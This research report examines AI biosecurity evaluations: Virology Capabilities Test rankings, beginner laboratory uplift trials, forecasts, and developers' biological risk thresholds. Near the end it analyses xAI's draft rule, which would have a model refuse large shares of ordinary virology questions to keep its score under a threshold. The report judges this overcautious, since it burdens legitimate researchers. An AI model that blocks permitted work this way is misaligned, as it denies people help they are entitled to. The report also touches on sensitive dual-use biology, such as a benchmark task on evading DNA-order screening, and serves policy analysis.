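| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 | 48.3% |
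| Biologists with Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 | 57.4% |
| Mythos Preview working alone | 5 runs | 4.0 | 57.4% |

Mythos Preview scored nine points higher on the VCT than Opus 4.6, and the biologists who used it had fewer critical failures. The two Opus models had almost the same VCT score, but their users' results differed by one critical failure. The difference may be due to chance or to the schedule, since the Opus 4.5 group could spread its 16 hours over four days and the other groups had three. Three models are far too few to show how closely VCT scores track protocol quality.

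Some readers of Anthropic's results have quoted average marks of 0.64 with Mythos Preview and 0.37 with the internet alone, but neither number appears in Anthropic's written account of the trial. *Section 2*, an online summary of the document, lists 0.27 for the control group and 0.68 for the model working alone, both taken from Anthropic's chart. The chart includes two internet-only groups, one from the earlier Opus 4.5 trial, so the readers may have looked at different ones. The counts of critical failures are more reliable because Anthropic states them in its text.

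Anthropic says the Mythos Preview group did significantly better than the internet-only group, which had just six people. But nobody produced a protocol that would have worked, and the best one had two critical failures. In a laboratory, a skilled biologist might find and correct those mistakes, but a beginner following the same protocol would probably see only that it had failed. Anthropic adds that writing even a perfect protocol would be far from carrying it out, because the procedure is difficult even for experts.

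### When the model gives instructions to a robot

*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) describes practical tasks from SecureBio's benchmark, in which a model has to produce something that works, using a programming environment and other software. One task is to design pieces of DNA that fit together, and another is to program a robot that mixes small volumes of liquid. A third tests whether a model can get round the checks that DNA suppliers make on orders.

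All the models outperformed the median expert on all three tasks. The experts had doctorates in biology or equivalent experience, and up to five hours for each task. They averaged 33% on the DNA design and 20% on the robot program. Claude Opus 4.6 had a perfect score on the DNA design in all ten runs, as did Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on the robot program. Models did worst on the screening task, which has no published method to follow.

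These comparisons probably exaggerate the models' advantage in biology. Every task involves programming, and SecureBio says the experts fell behind most consistently in coding. A biologist who knows how to join two pieces of DNA but makes a logical error in the program gets no credit for the biology. The panels were also small, with nine people on the robot task.

To see whether the programs worked outside a simulation, Liu and colleagues used OpenAI's o4-mini-high to control a real robot. A human assistant gave the model the instructions for a commercial DNA assembly kit, sent it photographs of the robot's deck, and told it what each container held. When a program wouldn't run, the assistant passed on the error message, and the model consistently fixed the fault on the next attempt. The researchers did the experiment three times, and sequencing showed that the DNA had joined correctly each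 time.

A robot can therefore replace some of the manual skill that beginners lack, at least for one routine step. The human assistant needed little judgement, although people still had to load the machine and handle the DNA afterwards. The model succeeded more often with the real robot than in the simulator, probably because it kept correcting its program until the program ran. Correcting mistakes this way is hard with living material, because there is no error message to help explain why cells died.

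SecureBio says that ABC-Bench covers "a narrow slice" of what someone would need to acquire and use a dangerous pathogen, and that the results don't show that AI has definitively lowered the threshold for developing biological weapons.

### How much skill can't be written down?

The usual objection to treating high test scores as evidence of danger is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people learn through practice rather than from written instructions. Romero-Severson and colleagues say that a lack of skill often stops an untrained person more than a lack of information does. On this view, a model could describe laboratory methods correctly and still be unable to teach someone to keep a culture free of contamination.

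Donoughe argues that scientists exaggerate how hard it is to put their knowledge into words, and that they overestimate their own abilities. He gives no figures, but he thinks people should prepare for the possibility that AI could soon do almost all of a scientist's thinking.

The Cambridge trial gives each side some support. More than half of the internet group learned to grow cells without a supervisor or an AI model. This had looked like a clear case of tacit knowledge, because students normally learn sterile technique and the look of healthy cells from a supervisor. Donoughe's suspicion that scientists exaggerate the difficulty seems right here. But the result also weakens the case for blaming AI, since videos and web pages were enough for most of the people who succeeded.

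Assembling DNA, by contrast, was much harder for beginners than the researchers had expected, partly because the models supplied wrong sequences. Choosing fragments takes calculation and can be written down completely, so this failure had little to do with tacit knowledge. Better models can fix that kind of failure, and may already have done so, since Opus 4.6 got perfect scores on DNA design.

Donoughe is also talking about reasoning, whereas the objection is partly about manual skill, so both could be right. A model might match a virologist's judgement about why an experiment failed, and its user might still contaminate the next one. People need practice to acquire manual skill, and the trial doesn't show how far they would get with more than eight weeks.

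### What newer models might change

No published laboratory trial appears to have tested beginners with models from 2026. The models in the Cambridge trial were among the best of their time, but Astra scored 14 points higher than o3 on the VCT, and newer models can do much more than answer questions. The estimate of 1.42 applies to mid-2025 and could be well out of date.

Trials are slow compared with the pace of model releases. Righetti, one of the Cambridge trial's two senior authors, says four frontier models came out while it was running. The trial cost $1.9 million and kept four people busy for more than a year, whereas he estimates that creating the VCT cost $0.4 million. He would like a trial about every six months to check whether benchmark scores still predict anything about real work. SecureBio is working on its own laboratory uplift studies. MCNAIR, whose researchers reviewed Anthropic's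 assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, has also asked the company to test more people.

More realistic written and simulated tests suggest that 2026 models still have weaknesses that matter in a laboratory. *LABBench2* (2026) rebuilt an older biology benchmark with open-ended answers and more lifelike material, and accuracy fell by 26 to 46%, depending on the model. *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026) required models to adapt published methods as scientists had done in real experiments, and to track how each change affected later steps. Claude Opus 5 scored 59.2%, and eight other models scored between 34.1% and 47.1%.

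In *TwinLab-Bench* (2026), models design experiments in simulated copies of real laboratories, where most results come from real data. The strongest model averaged less than 50 out of 100. Claude Opus 5.5's most common experimental error was accepting an explanation without a test that could rule out the alternatives. Someone who trusted that explanation could waste weeks on the wrong remedy. None of these three benchmarks includes a human user, so they can't replace a new trial.

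Righetti also points out that the Cambridge trial covers only one threat, a beginner who wants to do laboratory work that would otherwise be out of reach. The threat from a team of experts who use AI to design something new would be much harder to study, because such people are difficult to recruit, success is hard to define, and the research itself could be dangerous. He suspects that trials may underestimate what models can do in the real world, because many participants are slow to learn how to use them. Donoughe expects uplift studies to overestimate performance in some ways and "badly" underestimate it in others.

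### From laboratory skill to an outbreak

Researchers can't ethically test whether the work would lead to harm. Every participant in these trials worked with safe materials, towards a goal that someone else had set. A person planning an attack would also have to obtain a dangerous pathogen or the means to make one, set up a laboratory, avoid being caught and release the pathogen. The VCT doesn't test any of these steps, and neither can a trial that supplies the laboratory and materials.

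The only numbers for this step are forecasts. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought that if a repeat of the Cambridge trial found that AI made novices five times as successful, an outbreak caused by people would be only twice as likely. A fivefold gain is well above 2.62, the top of the original trial's interval. The forecasters' estimates moved closer together after they saw the trial's results and one another's forecasts.

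## How do outside biosecurity specialists read the rankings?

Outside specialists mostly accept that AI models outscore virologists on the VCT, but they disagree about what follows. Some see the result as a reason to demand safeguards immediately. Others think it is weak evidence of how many people could now make a dangerous virus, and a few doubt that such tests measure the threat at all. The field is small, and several of these specialists have ties to SecureBio or to AI developers.

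### Demands for safeguards

Tom Inglesby directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, which was not among the institutions behind the VCT. When the first results came out in April 2025, he told Chow that "a lot more people in the world with a lot less training" would be able to handle and manipulate viruses. He also expected benefits, including for scientists in countries that lack such expertise. He wanted the law to require an evaluation of every new language model before release, because conscientious companies pay for safety testing while their competitors can skip it.

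The one large laboratory trial gives Inglesby's prediction little support so far, since beginners with mid-2025 models completed the core tasks no more often than beginners without them. His proposal could still be right, because it would take regular testing to find out whether a newer model does help. But the VCT alone couldn't be the required test, because the leading models now score too high for it to show that they are safe.

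The test's makers went further than Inglesby. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, told Chow that companies would be "reckless" if they did not have good safeguards within six months. The Center for AI Safety relayed the study's recommendation to keep highly dual-use virology skills out of public AI systems and give them only to researchers whose identity and institution the developer has checked.

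Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue in AI Frontiers that, until now, only a few hundred virologists from top programmes had the skills needed to start a pandemic, and none wanted to. If language models give those skills to hundreds of millions of people, they argue, the chance of a deliberate release grows by orders of magnitude.

This argument depends on how many users can turn a model's advice into laboratory skill. Suppose there are 300 expert virologists and 300 million users. If one user in 100,000 gains the skill, that adds 3,000 people, and the total becomes 11 times as large. If only one in 10 million does, that adds 30 people, and the total grows by a tenth. The VCT tests the model without a user, so its results can't distinguish between these cases.

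Companies reacted to the results, which the researchers had sent to the major developers months before publication. According to Chow, OpenAI said it had added new protections against biological misuse to its latest models. Anthropic reported its models' scores without proposing specific measures, and Google declined to comment. The Center for AI Safety credits the study with new safeguards at xAI, but Chow reports only that xAI acknowledged the study in a policy document and said it would "potentially utilize" refusal training and filters.

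### The letter on DNA orders

The comparison with virologists reached Congress again in June 2026, in the Foundation for American Innovation's open letter *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The signatories ask legislators to make suppliers of synthetic DNA and RNA check their orders and customers. They write that AI systems outperform virologists with doctorates on laboratory-procedure questions in the virologists' own specialities. They don't name a test, but the wording fits the VCT, which gave virologists subsets of questions matched to their specialities. They then call the evidence about present-day threats "genuinely mixed".

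Many signatories have an interest in the subject. They include the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, who were asking Congress to regulate DNA suppliers, whereas Inglesby had asked it to regulate AI developers. Inglesby also signed, as did Kevin Esvelt of the MIT Media Lab, which helped create the VCT, and two senior staff of the OpenAI Foundation, which funds another part of SecureBio. Several DNA suppliers signed too. Many of the largest suppliers already screen orders voluntarily, and a law would impose the same costs on competitors that don't.

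Signing the letter doesn't show that someone finds the rankings alarming. Sayash Kapoor, co-author of the sceptical book *AI Snake Oil*, signed it, and the letter makes clear that the case for screening doesn't depend on any particular view of AI. Screening makes the materials harder to get. This guards against people who already have the necessary knowledge, and it matters more if models give that knowledge to more people, so the rankings mainly make screening more urgent.

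Some of the coverage was less cautious than the letter. Euronews' *Tech giants warn AI safety gaps could hand bioweapons to bad actors* (2026) and The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists* both repeated the comparison with virologists, and The Decoder's article left out the admission that the evidence is mixed. Its headline also goes beyond what the test measures.

Wormuth, a former US Army secretary who now heads NTI, gave a similar reason for signing. She wrote that AI outperforms "many" virologists with doctorates and provides knowledge that once took years in a laboratory to learn. SecureBio gives technical input to one of NTI's working groups.

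The letter supports the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, which Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar had already introduced in February 2026, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry*. The bill would require suppliers to screen orders and customers. In June it was still moving slowly through Congress.

### What the House hearing used

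SecureBio's leaders recall that the VCT came up repeatedly at the House Energy and Commerce Committee's hearing in December 2025, but its role appears smaller in the written record. Jassi Pannu, a colleague of Inglesby's who once worked at Google AI, testified at the hearing. Her overview of the field in *Examining Biosecurity at the Intersection of AI and Biology* (Pannu, 2025) mentions the VCT as evidence that some language models outperform expert virologists.

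Pannu asked Congress to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which has a contract with SecureBio, the resources to track language models through benchmarks and other evaluations. She also wanted a law on DNA synthesis. But she thought specialised biological models, such as those that design proteins, received too little attention compared with language models. The VCT doesn't test these specialised models.

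The excerpts in the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *O&I Subcommittee Holds Hearing on AI and Biotechnology* cover DNA screening, the detection of engineered pathogens and AI's potential benefits. They don't mention the test, though members may have discussed it at other points in the hearing. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues*, written to brief Congress, is more cautious than the letter and attributes the concern about misuse to "some researchers".

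### Accepting the scores but not the conclusion

Ho and Berg give the fullest outside argument for trusting the test while limiting what people infer from it. They reviewed what eight AI developers had published by June 2025 about their biological evaluations, and concluded that these evaluations were not strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to develop biological weapons.

Although the specialists find a low score reassuring, they treat a high score as ambiguous evidence of uplift, mainly because benchmarks almost always leave out complications of real work. They rated the VCT above other tests, but even there they didn't infer uplift from questions with fixed answers.

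Yet Ho and Berg largely supported Anthropic's decision to put stronger safeguards on Claude Opus 4. The tests made it plausible that AI could seriously help amateurs, and they considered that enough to justify a precaution. They work for Epoch AI, which didn't help make the VCT, but several of the test's authors, including Donoughe, gave them feedback on the review.

Ho and Berg also address the objection that language models don't add much risk because laboratory work needs manual skill. They reply that virologists discussing the risks don't seem to treat manual skill as much more important than other obstacles, and that some tacit knowledge isn't manual.

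The other objection, from virology experts whom Ho and Berg quote, is that suitable laboratories are expensive and "difficult to acquire without being noticed". Ho and Berg answer that quite a lot of people already have access to such laboratories, and that someone might not need one. The first point is weaker than it seems because it shifts the concern from amateurs to laboratory workers, most of whom have some training and therefore less to learn from a model.

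Ho and Berg expected that only physical trials could properly address these objections. They warned that even those trials might overstate or understate the benefit of AI, as the trial with 153 beginners may have done.

The UK government's AI Security Institute has found a similar advantage over experts in its own tests. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* states that models outperform experts with doctorates at answering open-ended questions, writing protocols and troubleshooting laboratory work. This makes it unlikely that the VCT's answer format or its particular virologists explain the models' whole lead on that test.

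The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also cites the VCT. According to BISI's summary, which has the same title, the report repeats the finding that o3 outperforms 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology protocols. BISI describes the report's central concern as the growing gap between what AI can do and the means of managing the risks. The o3 result was ten months old when the report came out in February 2026.

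In a later study for the research organisation RAND, *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) used item response theory to find which tasks still distinguish stronger models from weaker ones. Many tasks have become too easy to do this, but a set of difficult ones still does, and recent models have improved mostly on those. So a flat average can hide real progress. Ellison and colleagues describe the difficult tasks as "theorized" to be relevant to real-world risks, which leaves the link to actual misuse unproven. RAND also evaluates models itself, so it knows such tests well but isn't a detached observer.

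### Do the questions resemble the threat?

A more basic criticism is that a set of laboratory questions is a poor model of an attack. In *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models*, Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues (2025) raise five objections to existing benchmarks. Most of the researchers work for the consultancy Nemesys Insights, and they propose their own benchmark, so they have a reason to stress the faults of existing ones. The objections are to benchmarks in general, and some apply to the VCT more than others.

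| Objection to existing benchmarks | How far it applies to the VCT |
|---|---|
| Separate questions miss the links between parts of a threat | Fully. Each question is a self-contained laboratory problem. |
| Tests ignore differences in adversaries' abilities | Largely. The percentile compares models only with experts, though other studies have used the questions with novices. |
| Important parts of a threat are not biological | Fully. The VCT covers only laboratory work. |
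| Tests look for right answers and ignore uplift over ordinary sources | Partly. SecureBio removed questions that non-experts could answer with a web search, and Zhang and colleagues compared novices with and without AI. |
| Tests avoid the agents traditionally linked with biological weapons | Partly. SecureBio left out some hazardous virology, but its Human Pathogen Capabilities Test covers pathogens of special concern. |

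The last objection, from Ackerman and colleagues, is that a model's ability with one microbe may be a poor guide to its ability with another. Testers often use harmless microbes as stand-ins to avoid spreading dangerous information. But a model may have read little about laboratory work with a tightly controlled pathogen and a great deal about the pathogen's history as a weapon.

Their alternative has 1,010 open-ended prompts about threats from bacteria. In a pilot, 15 specialists in microbiology, biodefence and covert operations rated one model's answers for accuracy, completeness, novelty and safety. They also estimated how likely an ordinary user would be to accept each answer, which the VCT doesn't measure. Some bad answers would be obvious to any user, such as one in which the model mistook the bacterium *Brucella* for Brussels sprouts.

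The ratings are still experts' guesses about how a user would react. Each specialist judged about 200 to 400 answers, and a new model would need a new round of judging. The VCT has a fixed answer key, so comparing many models takes much less work. The two tests also cover different organisms, so Ackerman and colleagues' benchmark couldn't simply replace the VCT.

In *AIxBio Horizon Scan*, a review for NTI, Teran (2026) considers uplift studies "substantially more informative than typical benchmarking" because they check whether a model's scores on written tests translate into real ability for the people of concern. The best counterargument is that developers can run a benchmark before each release, but not a long trial.

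### What forecasters thought a high score would mean

The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts how much a strong VCT result would change the risk. For *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) recruited 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records. Of the experts, 27 had experience in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and 78% had doctorates. Donoughe co-wrote the study, so it isn't independent of SecureBio.

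In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, participants estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They then revised their estimates for 13 hypothetical advances in AI, including one in which a model matched the best of five teams of virologists on the VCT by early 2026. The table gives some of the experts' median estimates.

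| Assumption | Median expert's estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| No added assumption | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best team of virologists on the VCT | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to synthesise influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with protected AI models and compulsory DNA screening | 0.4% |

Most participants didn't expect a model to match the best team until after 2030. But when the institute and SecureBio checked, they found that o3, a model from April 2025, already could, so most participants' forecasts were off by at least five years. The result also shows that virologists working together wouldn't have been clearly ahead of the models of 2025.

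A later survey by the Forecasting Research Institute suggests that forecasters don't put the risk at 1.5% a year, although the condition for that estimate has been met. In the months after August 2025, the institute asked 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virology experts and 30 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, about a similar outbreak in 2028. The median forecast was still 0.3%, even though the definition now also included outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage.

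The two panels probably differed because the first imagined a much more capable AI than o3. Someone who thinks a feat is five or ten years away will picture the other advances that would come with it, so the test looks like a weaker sign of danger once an existing model manages the feat. The panels also contained different people, and some of the second may not have known about o3's result, but these explanations are less likely. The 1.5% is a poor estimate of the present risk because it reflects what experts thought a distant achievement would mean.

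The specialists' view of safeguards may be more useful. In the influenza scenario, safeguards removed about nine-tenths of the added risk, but they required the strongest models to remain closed, so that nobody could download them. The UK AI Security Institute, citing outside data, reports that open models are only four to eight months behind closed ones. Without rules for open models, safeguards at the leading companies may delay the added risk by less than a year.

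### What virologists expect

Practising virologists seem to have said almost nothing in public about the rankings, apart from those who helped with the test. The closest substitute is the later survey, in which 17 virology experts predicted the results of the laboratory trial before they were known.

| | Completed the core tasks with the internet only | Completed them with AI as well |
|---|---|---|
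| Virology experts' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists were the least accurate of the three groups, although with so few people the differences could be due to chance. They expected beginners to find the work much easier than the beginners actually did. This seems to conflict with Donoughe's view that scientists exaggerate how hard their knowledge is to pass on.

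The virologists also expected the smallest relative gain from AI. Their medians imply that AI would make success about a third more likely, while the superforecasters' medians imply that it would double the likelihood, though dividing one median by another gives only a rough idea of what any individual expected. The trial's pooled estimate for the core tasks was similar to the virologists' figure, at 1.32, but very uncertain. These figures suggest that virologists believed a beginner could already learn most of what was needed from online sources.

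Jennifer Doudna, who won a Nobel Prize in chemistry, is sceptical for another reason. According to Legis1, she said in June 2026 that biology is complex and that innovation still depends on humans. The VCT tests how well models troubleshoot experiments that use established methods, so its rankings don't contradict her view. A person trying to copy a known virus would need troubleshooting more than innovation.

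### Facts and caution

Axios' *A convergence of biological risks* (August 2026) still described the size of the danger from engineered pathogens as hotly debated. Part of that debate is about facts. In the later survey, a quarter of the forecasters put the risk of a large outbreak in 2028 at 0.005% or less, and a quarter put it at 1% or more, a difference of at least 200 times.

Three months later, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again after seeing the trial's results and one another's estimates. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 kept it and nine raised it, and the median fell to 0.2%. The forecasters expected 7% of beginners with AI to complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat of the trial, and 11% in 2030. A trial with current models could soon show whether these forecasters have underestimated AI, as the first panel did on the VCT.

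Specialists would still disagree about safeguards even if they agreed on the size of the risk. Even an increase of 0.1 percentage points in the yearly risk of an epidemic that kills at least 100,000 people would mean an average of 100 or more additional deaths a year. Whether that justifies a safeguard depends on the safeguard's drawbacks. Screening DNA orders disrupts little research, so people who doubt the rankings can still support it. Removing virology skills from public AI models would also take them away from the scientists whom Inglesby hoped to help, so it needs a stronger justification.

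Teran reports that several experts want governments and developers to set limits on acceptable risk before they commission more tests. Without such limits, she writes, evaluation results "cannot be translated into actionable policy". If that is right, the VCT's makers and their critics could agree on every score and still not agree on when a developer should withhold a model.

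## Do the rankings line up with developers' own risk levels?

The rankings line up only loosely with developers' own risk levels. In April 2025, OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of the virologists, yet OpenAI left it below the level at which its policy requires special biological safeguards. A month later, Anthropic put its stronger protections on Claude Opus 4, although none of the Claude models that SecureBio had ranked on the VCT by April 2026 had outscored the whole panel.

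A declared risk level is the biological danger category that a developer assigns to its model under its own safety policy. The developer tests the model, decides which level it has reached, and applies the safeguards the policy sets for that level. In 2025, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed twelve developers with such a policy.

### What the levels mean

The table summarises the biological risk levels in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). All three companies define these levels by the harm a model could contribute to and the kind of person it could help, and none uses a model's rank among experts.

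| Developer | Level | Who gets the help | What the help makes possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High | Novices with a basic technical background | Creating known biological or chemical threats |
| OpenAI | Critical | Experts, or nobody if the model works alone | A highly dangerous new threat, or the whole process of making a threat without human intervention |
| Anthropic | CB-1 (non-novel weapons) | People with, for example, an undergraduate science degree | Making or obtaining, and using, weapons that could do catastrophic damage |
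| Anthropic | CB-2 (novel weapons) | A well-funded team | New weapons that would otherwise require one of a few world-leading specialists |
| Google DeepMind | Tracked capability level | People with low to medium resources | Attacks causing significant but not severe harm |
| Google DeepMind | Critical capability level ("CBRN uplift level 1") | People with low to medium resources | Additional expected harm on a severe scale |

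CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. The names CB-1 and CB-2 come from Anthropic's threat models, which the online notes *CB Threat Models* summarise.

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* also bases its thresholds on catastrophic outcomes, including chemical and biological ones. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) is vaguer, and its passage on CBRN weapons defines no biological risk level. A later passage refers to "risk tiers" in a sentence that also appears word for word in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which then defines OpenAI's tiers.

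High and CB-1 are similar, since both concern people with some technical education and weapons that already exist. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of developers, describes an emerging consensus on a core threshold for biology. But developers measure a model's help against different baselines. OpenAI compares it with the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind compares it with a world without generative AI. The VCT percentile compares a model with people, so it can't show how much more the model helps than a search engine or an older chatbot would.

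The amount of harm that counts also varies. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Its Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI wrote to meet Californian and European rules, covers single incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. For CB-2, Anthropic has in mind consequences at least as bad as those of COVID-19.

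CB-2 is the risk level closest to a ranking against experts, because it requires a model to replace a scarce specialist. However, Anthropic means the kind of specialist of whom there are perhaps only hundreds in the world, and the model must help a team with everything from design to release. Scoring higher on a troubleshooting test than virologists with an average of six years' experience is a much lower bar. World Class Bio, SecureBio's test of rare knowledge, would be more relevant, though it too covers only knowledge.

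Developers can reword a risk level without renaming it. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, Anthropic's CB-2 used to concern help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". The new wording concerns replacing a world-leading specialist. Anthropic calls the change a clarification, but replacing such a specialist sounds harder than assisting a team that already has experts.

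OpenAI's examples match the VCT more closely than its definitions do. Tier 2 in the Frontier Governance Framework has the same definition as High, and OpenAI illustrates it with information that resembles direct contact with an expert, would be hard for a non-specialist to find online, and enables successful troubleshooting. SecureBio built the VCT to test whether models can provide almost exactly this kind of information. Ranking well on the VCT is therefore good evidence that a model can provide it, but the definition also requires that novices could use the help to create a threat.

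### Percentiles beside declared levels

The next table puts SecureBio's VCT percentiles beside the biological risk levels that developers assigned at release. A blank cell means there is no confirmed percentile or level, though the developer may still have assigned a level.

| Model | VCT percentile | Declared biological level |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53rd | Below High |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 75th | Below AI Safety Level 3 |
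| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81st | |
| o1 | 89th | Below High |
| o3 | 94th | Below High |
| Claude Opus 4 | | AI Safety Level 3, as a precaution |
| ChatGPT agent | | High, as a precaution |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100th | |
| GPT-5.5 | 100th | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100th | |
| Claude Mythos Preview | | CB-1 threshold "likely crossed" |
| Grok 4.6 | | |

Some of these entries are inferences. The three OpenAI models are listed as below High because OpenAI wrote on 15 April 2025, the day before it released o3, that its most advanced models weren't yet capable enough to pose severe biological risks without safeguards. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is listed as below AI Safety Level 3, then Anthropic's name for its higher set of protections, because Anthropic first activated those protections for Claude Opus 4. The entry for Mythos Preview comes from *CB Threat Models*, not from Anthropic.

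OpenAI probably treated GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol as High for biology. It protected both with biology filters, and its policy requires safeguards against misuse at that level. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) rates GPT-6 Astra, the next flagship, as Critical in cybersecurity but gives no level for biology.

Google introduced its tracked capability level in April 2026, after releasing Gemini 3.1 Pro. So although Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 both outscored every virologist, their risk levels would be hard to compare even if Gemini's were known. A model could be High under OpenAI's definition and still fall short of Google's critical level, which requires additional expected harm on a severe scale.

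### Why o3 and Claude Opus 4 were treated differently

The clearest mismatch came in spring 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic released models about five weeks apart and had similar definitions for their risk levels. Ho and Berg considered o4-mini, OpenAI's smaller model released with o3, broadly as capable as Claude Opus 4. Yet Anthropic activated its higher protections, while OpenAI didn't declare that its models had reached its High level.

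The two companies seem to have required different strengths of evidence. Ho and Berg report that Anthropic acted because it could no longer clearly rule out that Opus 4 could help someone make a weapon. Anthropic didn't claim to have shown that it could. In its April statement, OpenAI instead treated the lack of sufficient capability as something its tests had established.

By July 2025, OpenAI had moved towards Anthropic's position. It treated ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and operate a computer for its user, as High in biology. The definition of High hadn't changed since April, but an agent can carry out a series of steps that a chatbot can only describe. OpenAI had also become more cautious. In the Frontier Governance Framework, it says it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it couldn't rule this out, even without direct evidence.

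The state of OpenAI's safeguards may also have affected when it declared a model High. Its policy forbids releasing a High model until the safeguards are good enough, so declaring High before then would delay the launch. BABL AI's *OpenAI Unveils New Safeguards as AI Nears 'High' Capability Threshold in Biology* reported that, as OpenAI approached the threshold, it was preparing with refusal training, detection systems and expert attacks on the safeguards. The article quoted OpenAI as rejecting the idea of waiting for a biological threat before deciding how much protection was enough.

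A rise in o3's rank can't explain the policy change. According to SecureBio, GPT-5.5 was the first OpenAI model to outscore every virologist on the VCT, and it came nine months after ChatGPT agent. If SecureBio ranked ChatGPT agent, the agent trailed at least one virologist.

### What else goes into the decision

OpenAI runs automated tests on every model its framework covers. It sets an "indicative threshold" for each test in advance, and a model that passes one may have reached the High or Critical level. Its Safety Advisory Group then reviews the results and can ask for "deep dives", such as laboratory studies, questioning by experts or outside assessments. OpenAI makes the final decision by judging the evidence as a whole, including how sound the tests were.

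Developers' own tests cover more of the route to a weapon than the VCT does. OpenAI divides that route into five stages, from having an idea to releasing the agent, and laboratory troubleshooting is only one of the things it tests. OpenAI also warns that some tests can help rule out a risk level, but that a high score on them doesn't prove a model has reached it.

Trials with people are more directly relevant to these definitions because they measure what users gain. They can also find expert-quality answers without confirming uplift. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), a team from Amazon and Nemesys Insights, had participants write plans for simulated attacks. Participants in the biological part had all completed at least one relevant college course but had not finished a degree in the subject.

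One group worked with an AI model from the start, and another had only an ordinary search engine. A third group planned without the model on the first day and revised the plan with it on the second. Specialists then graded the plans without knowing which group had written them. Comparing the groups let the researchers distinguish help with writing a new plan from help with improving an existing one.

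Gupta and colleagues also considered separately whether the model's instructions were as good as those of an experienced teacher with a doctorate, and whether people with the model did significantly better than people with public tools. Rankings tend to merge these two questions. Plans written with the model sometimes earned ratings equivalent to an expert's, but the researchers confirmed material uplift only for radiological weapons. The study shows that a model can meet an expert standard without meeting one based on uplift, but because it assessed only written plans, it can't show what the participants could have done in a laboratory.

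Uplift thresholds can be unclear too. In one Claude Opus 4 trial on acquiring a biological weapon, Anthropic measured uplift as a multiple of the score people achieved with the internet alone. Ho and Berg point out that this baseline was 25%, so a fivefold threshold would seem to require a score of 125%. That could make sense if scores can exceed 100%, but Anthropic didn't publish the range.

Developers may also take their competitors into account. Google DeepMind says that releasing a model probably adds little risk if equally capable models with few safeguards are already public. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if another company releases a High or Critical model without comparable protection, provided that OpenAI says so publicly, doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remains more protective than that company. The same model could therefore get different safeguards in different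 years, even if its percentile stayed the same.

Outsiders have few ways to check these judgements. The newsletter post *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the new tracked level but criticises Google for still relying on internal judgement with limited external accountability. The criticism also applies to OpenAI. Its Safety Advisory Group may ask for independent opinions, but OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the group's recommendations.

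### A VCT score as a formal trigger

xAI once proposed a VCT score as a formal threshold. In xAI's *Risk Management Framework (Draft)* (2025), published that February, the threshold is "X% (e.g. 15%)", so the company hadn't settled on a number. For comparison, it listed the experts' average of 22.1% and a score of 35.4% for the best language models in January 2025.

xAI's proposal worked the opposite way to a test for High. xAI wrote that Grok's safeguards would be adequate only if the model's scores stayed within the thresholds, and that refusing to answer was one way to keep them there. A model that could answer correctly could therefore pass by refusing.

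This rule would have been blunt, because the test covers mostly everyday virology. A model that scored 35.4% when it answered everything would have to refuse about 58% of the questions, chosen at random, to bring its score down to 15%. A model that scored 67.4%, as Grok 4.6 did in xAI's own test, would have to refuse about 78%. SecureBio left overtly hazardous material out of the VCT, so many of those refusals would affect ordinary researchers. xAI did allow exceptions for vetted users and for releases whose benefits outweighed their risks.

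xAI has since moved away from the idea. In xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), which followed in August, stronger safeguards depend on what a user asks for. In its 2026 framework, xAI says only that it may use public and internal benchmarks, and that the final decision reflects an overall judgement. It names neither the VCT nor a score for biological risk.

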